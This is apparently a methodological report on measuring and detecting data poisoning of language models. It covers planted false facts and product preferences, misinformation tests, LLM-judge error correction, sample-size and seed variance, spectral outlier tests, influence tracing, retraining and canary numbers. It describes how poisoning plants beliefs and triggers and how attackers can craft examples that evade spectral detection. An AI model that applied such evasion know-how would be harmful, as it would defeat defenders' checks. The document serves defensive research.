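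Swapping the names largely cancels the effects of length and rare words, because both answers contain the same words, but it doesn't cancel the effect of word order. In all nine example questions that Graf and colleagues published, the planted company comes first, as in "Which planes do pilots prefer flying, Boeing or Airbus?" A model that tends to repeat names in the order it read them would score above 50% without preferring either company. This may partly explain why their clean models scored between 51% and 57%. Asking every question in both orders would remove the problem.

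As with HP and Epson, the score doesn't show how far ahead an answer is. In Tian and Rizoiu's two smallest models, the false capital was ahead in every direct comparison after 1,000 added statements. In related runs, Tian and Rizoiu converted the scores into a preference between 0% and 100%, and the false capital averaged only 61% in one model and 57% in the other.

After 500 added statements, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, the odds in favour of the truth were about 1.2 to 1 per token, down from about 100 million to 1 in the clean model. A tester who recorded only which answer the model favoured would have reported no effect in those 15 cases, so the size of D is worth reporting too.

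A comparison of two prepared answers also forces the model to take a side. A model that leans towards Citroën in such a comparison might tell a customer that both cars are fine. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. For one Llama model, the correlation between its stated values and its choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when it could give neutral answers to the questions about values. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas as well.

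### Rating answers that the model writes

A model's written answers are closer to what users see than its scores for prepared answers, and they sometimes contain false claims that comparing those scores misses. In one run, Tian and Rizoiu found that a Llama model asserted a false capital in 17 answers, but in ten of those cases it scored the true capital higher as a prepared answer. The wording of the request also mattered, and the same model asserted the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when asked for a city but for 11 of 12 when asked for a sentence.

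Someone then has to label the answers, and narrow labels, such as whether an answer names Berlin, are more reliable than broad ones. In Tian and Rizoiu's study, two people labelled 660 answers about capitals without knowing which model wrote each one, and they agreed on 656. When they judged whether 240 longer texts had responded to the question at all, they agreed on only 52.5%, and Tian and Rizoiu reported no results that depended on that label.

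Labelling by hand is slow, so many researchers use another language model as a judge. Suppose the judge flags a share $q_1$ of the biased answers and correctly passes a share $q_0$ of the unbiased ones. If a share θ of the answers is really biased, the judge flags

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

With $q_1$ = 90% and $q_0$ = 95%, a model that gives biased answers 10% of the time appears to do so 13.5% of the time, and a model at 20% appears to be at 22%. The real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the formula for θ:

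$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the first model this gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 10%. The tester estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ by having people label a sample of the same answers.

A judge whose errors differ between the polluted and clean models is a bigger problem, because it can make an effect appear where there is none. For example, polluted training might make a model's prose sound more like advertising without making its recommendations more biased, and the judge might then wrongly flag 10% of that model's unbiased answers but 5% of the clean model's. If both models were really biased 10% of the time and the judge caught 90% of those cases, it would flag 18% of the polluted model's answers and 13.5% of the clean model's. That apparent shift of 4.5 points would be larger than the 2.6 points that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model after post-training.

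*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where judge errors reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, a Gemma model was 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model. Two LLM judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind because they were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A method that used human labels for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead, but made its lead about three times too large.

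Those models came from different developers. A polluted model and its matched control are much more alike, so a judge would probably treat them more evenly, but the tester still has to check this with human labels for both. Collecting more judged answers doesn't remove a judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports comparisons in which uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased.

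Leaving out unclear answers can also distort the comparison. Slocum and colleagues had a judge decide whether each answer fitted the implanted fact or the true one, and skipped ambiguous answers. On questions about recent events, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time and the trained model 20%. If half of each model's remaining answers had been false, both would have scored 50%, even though the trained model would have made false claims on 40% of all questions and the original on 25%.

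### Accuracy on one subject or for one group

When a task has correct answers, the tester can compare the error rates of the polluted and clean models on the suspected subject or group, as in the formula for target damage. If the tester uses the original model instead of a matched control, the result can be badly wrong.

Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model, on statements that named either Madrid or Beijing as the capital of Spain. They tested it on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The original model scored 77.354%, the truthfully trained model 73.280% and the falsely trained one 72.967%. The fall from the original model splits into two parts:

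$$\underbrace{72.967-77.354}_{-4.387}=\underbrace{(73.280-77.354)}_{-4.074}+\underbrace{(72.967-73.280)}_{-0.313}$$

About 93% of the fall also occurred after training on truthful texts, probably because the model forgot other things while learning from such a narrow set. Training on false texts lowered the score by only 0.31 points more, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24.

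Results for single subjects can be even more misleading. Another version of the experiment taught the model to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The number of correct answers on 135 anatomy questions fell from 106 to 85 after this training, but it also fell to 84 after truthful training, so the drop is not evidence of damage from false anatomy. Only six questions in the whole benchmark mention the spleen, and the falsely trained model got both questions about its location right, even though it preferred the false location in all 12 direct tests.

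Comparison with the original model can also hide an effect. When Tian and Rizoiu put five solved examples before each question, the original model scored 72.07% and the one trained on the false capital scored 72.08%, so the false training seemed to have no effect. But the truthful control scored 73.24%, which is 1.16 points higher than the falsely trained model, with an interval that excludes zero. They ran this test after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The two results also show that the measured effect can depend on the prompt format.

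### Decisions that rest on the answer

Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game to test whether a false answer affects what someone does with it. A board shows eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one planted in the training data. Without being shown the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. One wrong answer does not change the pick. Because every model gets the same questions and the same rule, their picks can differ only if their answers do. None of the training texts mention the game.

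The table gives averages over five training seeds, with 1,000 added statements for each target country.

| Model (parameters) | False answer ahead in direct tests | False card picked: clean model | False card picked: polluted model | True card picked: clean model | True card picked: polluted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
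| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear (48 billion) | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, while picks of the false card rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. For Qwen3.5, the increase was 2.4 points, smaller than the 3.4-point spread between its polluted runs.

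Seven of the eight polluted models also lost more correct picks than they gained false ones. Gemma picked the true card 26.4 points less often but the false card only 10.3 points more often, so counting only the planted answer would miss more than half of the damage to its decisions. The two figures can differ because the rule may settle on a third city if some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin.

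Part of the gap between answers and decisions comes from the design of the game. The smallest model chose the false capital 94.5% of the time when it could pick directly from all eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, its answer matched the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. So most of the drop comes from the change to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, before the rule picks a card. Small models are bad at such questions, and the clean version of the smallest model picked the right card only 56.5% of the time.

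Slocum and colleagues found a much closer link between models' false beliefs and their actions than Tian and Rizoiu did. In one case, a model set a smart oven to 450°F. Slocum and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on thousands of varied documents about each fact, while Tian and Rizoiu trained smaller models repeatedly on a few sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues' tasks were also more natural. Researchers would need to test the same models on both kinds of task to show how much of the difference in results is due to the game.

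### Subtracting the disagreement between clean models

Some picks would change even if nobody had added a false statement, because two truthful models don't always agree. Let T(X, Y) be the share of boards on which model X picks the true card and model Y picks the false one. With clean models A and B and polluted model P, Tian and Rizoiu define the excess as

$$T_{\text{excess}}=T(A,P)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[T(A,B)+T(B,A)\big]$$

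After 500 added statements, the smallest model switched from the true to the false card on 63 of 825 boards, or 7.6%. The two clean models disagreed in this way on about 1.2% of boards on average, so the excess was 6.4 points. This is smaller than the total rise in false picks, 11.6 points, because it leaves out boards where the clean model had picked some other wrong card.

They then split the countries by whether the polluted model still favoured the true capital in a direct test. The excess was 6.1 points for countries that passed and 6.6 for those that failed, each uncertain by about 4 points either way. Decisions were clearly affected even for countries that passed, because the model's support for the true capital, as measured by the odds, had nearly disappeared in both groups.

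### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters, according to the paper's appendix) on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, using three training seeds for each. The 100 inserted passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then asked the trained models 12 questions about the fires.

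Of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 contained claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183 and others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a tester who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out what taught the models this story, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, with 12 answers for each combination.

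| Number in the training passages | Wording in the training passages | Answers that claim arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the number and the story separately. Tests therefore need to score each claim in a planted text on its own.

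As training went on, models trained on the false posts became less likely to repeat the exact figure of 183 when asked how many people police had charged. They gave it in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in only 3 by the end. But most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is still far too high. When the researchers checked whether each reply fell on the correct side of two thresholds, 50 and 100, the number of errors rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 over the same period.

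Wrong decisions also rose in the neutral control, from 55 to 68, so the rise can't be attributed to the false posts. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 23 decisions to 18, so most of the difference at the early checkpoint remained even though the planted number had almost disappeared.

### What corrective training did not restore

In one correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced all the true statements about the target countries with false ones, then trained the polluted models on the true capitals. The models went back to favouring the true capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in the game, they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same corrective training scored 88.4%.

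The polluted models scored between 81% and 94% in the game before the correction, so the corrective training damaged an ability they still had. The researchers' conclusion that correction restored the answer but not the decisions built on it is therefore true only of the final result. The corrected models picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards, which shows that the old falsehood did not persist in their decisions. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, and did badly even on questions whose answer was the same for both capitals. They had apparently lost the ability to answer this kind of question. Clean models given the same training kept it, so the earlier pollution must have contributed to the loss.

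The result comes from one small model, one kind of fact and three runs. In a second experiment, the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web. After correction, game accuracy was 82.7%, down from 88.8%, and polluted models lost more accuracy than clean ones in some runs but not in others. The false statements still had some effect, since the margin in favour of the true capital was much smaller in corrected models than in clean ones. Anyone who tests a repair should therefore run the same measures before and after it, on both polluted and clean models.

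### How many answers a test needs

If two models each answer n different questions, the number needed to detect a shift of size Δ is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{\Delta^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates for the two models. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Near 50%, the term in square brackets is about 0.5. A shift of 2.6 points then needs

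$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times 0.5}{0.026^2}\approx 5{,}800$$

answers from each model, and a shift of 19 points needs about 110. Halving the shift quadruples the number of answers. The 60 questions that Graf and colleagues used could reliably detect a shift of about 26 points on this basis.

Effects are easier to detect when a clean model almost never shows the behaviour. Detecting a rise from 1.1% to 2.8%, as in Llama 3.1's false picks, would take about 1,030 independent answers, while detecting an equal shift near 50% would take about 13,600.

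These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same two companies partly repeat each other. If questions come in groups of m on the same topic, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, n questions give only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 60 questions in three groups of 20, even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 21, so a tester learns more by adding new comparisons than by rewording old ones.

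### Asking both models the same questions

Testers need fewer questions if they ask both models the same ones. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and subtracting one model's results from the other's removes this shared variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing results by question typically halves the variance of the difference. That would reduce the 5,800 questions to about 2,900.

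The comparison can be even more precise when the two models are closely matched. In the MMLU test of the Spanish capital, the clean model alone was right on 768 questions and the polluted model alone on 724. The models had the same result on the other 12,550 questions, so the variance of the difference depends only on the 1,492 where they differed, or 10.6% of the total. That variance is about 3.7 times smaller than it would be with two separate sets of questions. At that rate of disagreement, detecting a shift of 2.6 points would take about 1,230 questions.

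When models write their answers, chance also enters through the choice of words, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise, but that is often the larger part. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that would count as significant fell as follows:

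| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 11 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same questions, answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers involves no prediction noise, because the calculation gives the same result every time. The tester can reduce the remaining noise only by adding questions. Wang studied tests with right and wrong answers, so the results might differ for questions about opinions.

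### Training more than one model

Even an unlimited number of questions shows only how two particular models differ. Training either one again with another seed might change the result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same model on the same Greek texts three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions, a standard deviation σ of 4.4 points. They give a formula for the number of models to train in each group:

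$$S\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The study would have needed about 11 models per group for a 90% chance of detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points. With the same standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2.6-point shift would require about 45 clean and 45 polluted models. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, three of each would be enough to detect that shift.

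The spread depends heavily on what the tester measures. The three Greek models reasoned in Greek equally consistently, despite their different scores. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. On ordinary test recordings, the error rate varied by only 0.04 points between runs. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate of any group in another dataset, it varied by 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval, based on one run, was 1.76 points wide. A tester who compares one clean model with one polluted model could easily mistake a difference between seeds for an attack on one group of speakers.

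More recordings would not have reduced the spread in results between random seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, that spread hardly changed, although the confidence interval for the gap between groups became nine times narrower.

Pretraining may be steadier than these shorter training runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training apart from a few outliers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five fine-tuning seeds on one language task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

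Giving a clean model and its polluted partner the same seed can remove much of this variation, but not reliably. In the spleen experiment, the accuracy of the clean models varied by 1.3 points across three seeds, while the difference between partners varied by less than 0.2 points. In the experiment on the Spanish capital, the partners differed by about 0.3 points in two pairs, but in the third the clean model fell to 61.1% and its polluted partner scored 10.4 points higher. Nothing suggests that training on a false capital improved the model, but a tester who ran only the third pair might have concluded that it did.

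## How can deliberate pollution be told apart from ordinary data noise?

Suppose a tester has compared enough models on enough questions to be sure that one favours Citroën over Renault. The tester has established an effect, but may still not know its cause (which training data, if any, produced the preference) or whether there was intent (whether anyone placed those data there to change a model). If the tester traces the preference to motoring journalists who honestly liked Citroën's seats, the cause is known, but nobody intended the effect.

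The statistical pattern of errors in a dataset seems to show whether they were deliberate. Accidental errors should skew the data in all directions and cancel out, while planted ones should all skew it the same way.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Take numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and replace 0.1% of them with the value 3. The expected mean becomes

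$$0.999\times 0+0.001\times 3=0.003$$

however many numbers there are. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's mean and the expected one, is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n numbers, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. The last column below shows what happens if the attacker plants 250 values whatever the size of the dataset.

| Numbers in the dataset | Standard error | Shift from 0.1% planted | Shift from 250 planted |
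|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.003 (0.3 standard errors) | 0.075 (7.5 standard errors) |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.003 (3 standard errors) | 0.00075 (0.75 standard errors) |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.003 (30 standard errors) | 0.0000075 (0.075 standard errors) |

Random variation hides the 0.1% contamination among 10,000 numbers, but the contamination is clear among 100 million. Independent errors, by contrast, average out as the dataset grows. If every number also had its own random error, equally likely to be too high or too low and with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be 41% larger, but it would still fall to 0.00014 at 100 million.

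A fixed number of planted values gets harder to spot as the dataset grows. An attack that needs only 250 documents is therefore harder to detect in a larger corpus, at least with a test of averages.

The mean also doesn't show which values someone planted. Among 10,000 clean numbers, 13 or 14 exceed 3 by chance, so ten planted 3s are not extreme and would stand out only because they are identical.

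### How much error a learner can tolerate

Learning theory, which studies what a program can learn from a given number of examples, draws a similar contrast for classifiers with two labels. In its mildest model of noise, each training label flips with probability η, independently of everything else. A rule with a true error rate of R then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

$$\eta+(1-2\eta)R$$

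As Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, random label flips keep competing rules in the right order. If 40% of labels flip at random, a rule with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 41% of the labels, and a rule with an error rate of 10% disagrees with 42%. The better rule still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 1, so the learner needs about 25 times as many examples to detect it. With enough data, the learner can still identify the better rule at any flip rate below one half.

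Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the worst case, where an adversary who knows the right answers writes the bad examples. If a learner must guarantee an error rate below e for every possible mix of examples, it can tolerate malicious examples only at a rate below

$$\frac{e}{1+e}$$

however much data and computing power it has. For a target error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%.

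Diochnos gives a simplified version of the proof, which can be illustrated with mail filters. Suppose invoices make up 10% of honest mail, and two candidate filters handle all other mail correctly, but one passes invoices and the other blocks them. The attacker writes one training example in eleven, always an invoice with the wrong label. Out of 1,100 examples, 900 are other mail, 100 are correctly labelled invoices and 100 are wrongly labelled invoices. Whichever filter is right, the training data contains equal numbers of invoices with each label, so the learner can't tell which filter to choose, and more data in the same proportions doesn't help. If it picks the wrong filter, its error rate is 10%.

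Random flips would have spread the same number of errors over all the mail, leaving most invoices correctly labelled. The malicious errors do more harm because they all fall on one subject. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), when a share η of the examples is malicious, a learner that must settle on one fixed rule can reduce its error to about η/(1 − η), and no learner can guarantee less than half of that. At η = 0.1%, the first figure is about 0.1%, which could mean that the learner gets everything wrong on a subject that makes up one case in a thousand.

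These proofs concern classifiers with two labels, and no equivalent limit exists for what a language model says about cars. Diochnos's scheme distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the examples to corrupt are selected. In a noise process, chance determines which examples may be corrupted, even if an adversary then chooses the corruption, whereas a poisoner picks the targets within a budget. Someone who plants text on the web fits neither description exactly, because they choose the subject and wording, but crawlers and filters determine which pages reach the model.

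### Natural bias also points one way

Honest errors in real text are rarely independent, because people copy from each other, share misconceptions and write more about some things than others. These errors can therefore also lean in one direction. In the numerical example, an instrument that reads 0.003 too high would produce the same result as the planted 3s, so the test can detect a directed error but cannot show whether it was deliberate. The test also works only because the true mean is known to be 0, whereas nobody knows the true share of web pages that should prefer Citroën's seats.

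Learning theory partly allows for uneven errors with Massart noise, in which some examples are more likely than others to have a wrong label, as when certain pictures are hard for people to identify. As long as the chance of a wrong label stays below one half for every example, enough data still leads to the right answer. But if most pages on a subject repeat the same misconception, more data reinforces the mistake. An attacker can produce the same effect by planting most of the pages on an obscure subject.

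A natural bias can look organised. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that an international standard for place codes lists Taiwan as a province of China. Booking sites and company databases copy the standard so that their systems work together, which puts one side's wording on many pages. Ko didn't measure how often this wording appears in training data, but it could affect a language model without anyone intending it to.

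Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, left the labels unchanged, and found that adding a hat to other pictures made the classifier more likely to classify them as cats. They also found that tennis balls act as a trigger nobody planted, because they are so closely tied to their label in ImageNet that adding one to another picture can change the classifier's prediction. They conclude that planted patterns are indistinguishable from natural ones unless the investigator assumes something about the data or the attack. Every detection method therefore depends on such an assumption and fails when that assumption is false.

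A researcher who planted the text can separate its effect from natural bias by comparing the model with one trained on the same data, but with the planted text replaced by clean text. An investigator who starts from a finished model can't set up this comparison because they don't know which text to replace.

### Signs of design and their innocent explanations

The documents themselves may contain clues to intent. In the examples below, a hypothetical investigator has found a group of pages that praise Citroën's seats.

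| Sign | What the investigator finds | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Common direction | 19 of 20 pages prefer Citroën | The seats are better, or reviewers follow each other |
| Near-duplicates | The same three sentences appear on 400 sites | Shops copied the manufacturer's product description |
| Shared source | One company owns most of the sites | A publisher runs many local newspapers |
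| Timing | Most pages appeared in the same week | Citroën launched a new model |
| Concentration | The pages discuss seats and little else | A specialist site reviews seats |

Several of these signs often share one innocent cause. A press release about a new seat would produce near-duplicates that lean in the same direction, come from the same source, appear at about the same time and concentrate on one subject. An investigator who counted these as five separate pieces of evidence would be badly misled.

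The weight of a sign depends on how often it occurs in ordinary pages. Suppose one in 1,000 one-sided groups of pages is an attempt to influence models, and near-duplicates occur in 90% of those groups and 5% of the others. Finding near-duplicates raises the probability of an attempt to

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9+0.999\times 0.05}\approx 1.8\%$$

If close timing had the same two rates and occurred independently of near-duplicates, finding both would raise the probability to about 24%. But if ordinary press releases always produced both signs together, finding the second would not change the probability. These rates are made up for illustration, and real ones would be hard to estimate because investigators have few confirmed cases.

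Even a planned campaign may not have been aimed at models. A company that pays for favourable articles usually wants to persuade readers. Its articles may also bias a model, but they are deliberate pollution only if someone placed them for that purpose. Features that make little sense for human readers would be stronger evidence, such as a page that shows crawlers different text from what visitors see, or a meaningless phrase that always comes before the same odd output. But showing crawlers different text could also be an old trick to raise a site's search ranking. Messages, contracts or payment records would be better evidence of intent than any property of the text.

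### Looking for documents that stand out

Developers and others with access to the training data can search for unusual documents. A spectral test turns each document into a vector $r_i$, often taken from a neural network's internal state after it has read the document. It then finds the direction v in which the vectors vary most, and scores each document by how far it lies from the average $\bar r$ in that direction:

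$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The investigator inspects or removes the documents with the highest scores. The network processes each document only once, so scoring them takes far less computation than training.

The test depends on planted documents forming a distinct group that is large enough to affect the overall variation. If they make up a share ε of the data, and their average lies at a distance Δ from the clean average, they add

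$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$$

to the variance in that direction. In the example with the planted 3s, this is about 0.009, compared with a natural variance of 1. For 0.1% of documents to double the variance, the two averages would have to be about 32 standard deviations apart. If a third of the documents were planted, as in the earlier example of the rare disease, a distance of about 2 would be enough. A spectral test therefore has a much better chance on one subject than on a whole corpus, provided the investigator knows which subject to examine.

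Khaddaj and colleagues note that such tests catch many kinds of attack, but an attacker who knows about the test can design examples that the network represents much like clean ones. Legitimate documents can also stand out. Pages in a small language such as Breton would form a distinct group in a mostly English corpus, and a developer who removed the highest-scoring documents without reading them might remove Breton from the corpus.

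### Tracing an answer to its sources

An investigator can start from a suspicious answer and look for its cause in the training data. The easiest way is to search the data for matching text. This may find a copied sentence quickly, but it can miss a paraphrase, and it would find nothing in the subliminal learning experiments, where a model picked up a preference from data that never mentioned it. A match also doesn't show that the document affected the answer, since the model might have given the same answer without it.

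Influence estimates try to measure whether a document mattered. As before, adding a small share ε of data whose loss has slope g shifts the parameters by roughly $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$. If $g_a$ is the slope of the loss on the suspicious answer, that loss changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\,g_a^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

A large fall means the data made the answer more likely. Computing the curvature H exactly is infeasible for a large model, so some methods leave it out and check only whether the two slopes point in the same direction.

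Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this fast enough for a whole post-training dataset. They used only the network's last four blocks and compressed the slopes, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. To test the method, they took models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their similarity to the models' harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

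Even the better figure is not good enough to pick out rare documents. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would catch about 22% of the harmful ones. In a corpus of a million documents with 250 planted, an investigator would have to read about 10,000 clean documents to find 55 planted ones. For the Qwen model, such a threshold would catch about six of the 250.

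Investigators who use different attribution methods may also get quite different lists of suspect documents for the same model answer. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, the output of a separate text-comparison model, or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well on rankings, but agreement between types was low and depended on the task.

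Some defences assume that planted examples have unusually high influence. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes one that uses this assumption to narrow down suspect examples in the training data of summarising models. The assumption is plausible when a few examples have to create a new habit, but less so for a preference about a familiar subject. In the simple formula for competing statements, (c + k)/(n + k), a planted page in favour of Citroën moves the model exactly as much as an honest one. An influence estimate could therefore correctly identify all the pages behind the preference without showing which ones were planted.

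Reddy and colleagues' main experiment also shows that finding the data behind unsafe behaviour doesn't reveal whether anyone planted it. They removed the 20% of a public post-training dataset that most resembled unsafe answers in its effect on a model. Training on the rest cut the success rate of one standard attack on models' safety training by up to 22%. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, and nothing suggests that anyone had put them there to make models unsafe. The paper also describes a 2024 study by He and colleagues, in which training on 100 harmless-looking examples, many of them lists and maths questions, raised the success rate of such attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

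### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct way to test whether suspect documents caused an effect is to retrain the model without them and see whether the effect disappears. The retrained model serves as a matched clean control, but one training run of each model is not enough.

This takes a lot of computation even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) to check its influence estimates by retraining. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used 128 GPU-hours to train each 1.4-billion-parameter model on only 10 billion tokens. At that rate, training the 90 models needed to detect a 2.6-point shift when scores vary between seeds by 4.4 points would take about 11,500 GPU-hours. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image classifiers on random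 halves of the data to measure precisely how strongly one planted pattern affected such a classifier, but their practical detection method uses an approximation.

Retraining can also wrongly rule out polluted documents. If the investigator removes only some of the documents that contain a trigger, the model may still learn it from the rest, and the removed ones will appear to have had no effect. The same can happen if journalists repeated a planted claim in good faith, because their articles would remain in the data after the original pages were removed.

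If the effect disappears when the model is retrained without the suspect documents, those documents contributed to it. The result doesn't show whether anyone added them to bias the model, because removing every honest review that preferred Citroën would also weaken the model's preference for it.

### When nobody knows which subject to test

An investigator with a tip about Citroën can put all the available questions into one test. Without a tip, the investigator has to search. Suppose someone compares a model with a clean one on 1,000 subjects and counts a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. If the two models don't really differ on any subject, the search still gives

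$$1{,}000\times 0.05=50$$

false alarms on average. If one subject is polluted and the test detects it, it will be one of about 51 alarms, with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it roughly triples the number of answers each test needs. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 2.6-point shift would take about 17,800 independent answers per model on each subject instead of 5,800, or nearly 18 million per model for the whole search.

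Testing in two stages requires fewer answers. The investigator first screens all 1,000 subjects at a 5% threshold, then retests the 51 or so that are flagged, using new questions and a 0.1% threshold. The second stage needs about 12,600 answers per subject, which brings the total for both stages to 6.4 million per model, and on average only 0.05 false alarms remain. However, this method is more likely to miss the polluted subject. If each stage has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that both do is 64%.

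These corrections only address differences that arise by chance. Two models from different developers will have real differences on hundreds of subjects because their developers chose different data, and testing with new questions will confirm those differences. A more thorough search will find more of these natural biases. Triggers are even harder to find, since the investigator would have to guess a phrase that could be almost anything.

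### A signal fixed in advance

Outsiders face a further difficulty with commercial models because they can't see the training data or retrain the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, examine the related case of a writer who wants to prove that a developer used a certain article. The writer can show that the model predicts the article unusually well, but not how well it would have done so without training on the article. Comparing the article with ones published after the training cutoff doesn't help, because newer articles differ in other ways, such as the events they mention. As a result, nobody can say how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer used an article.

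A writer can avoid this problem by adding something random to each article before publishing, such as the nine-digit number suggested by Zhang, Das and colleagues. Later, the writer compares the probability the model assigns to the real number with the probabilities it assigns to all the other numbers that could have come up. If the model never trained on the article, the real number ranks among the top k of N possibilities with a probability of at most k/N. For the top 1,000 of a billion numbers, that is at most one in a million. The calculation needs no clean model, because the numbers that weren't chosen serve as the comparison.

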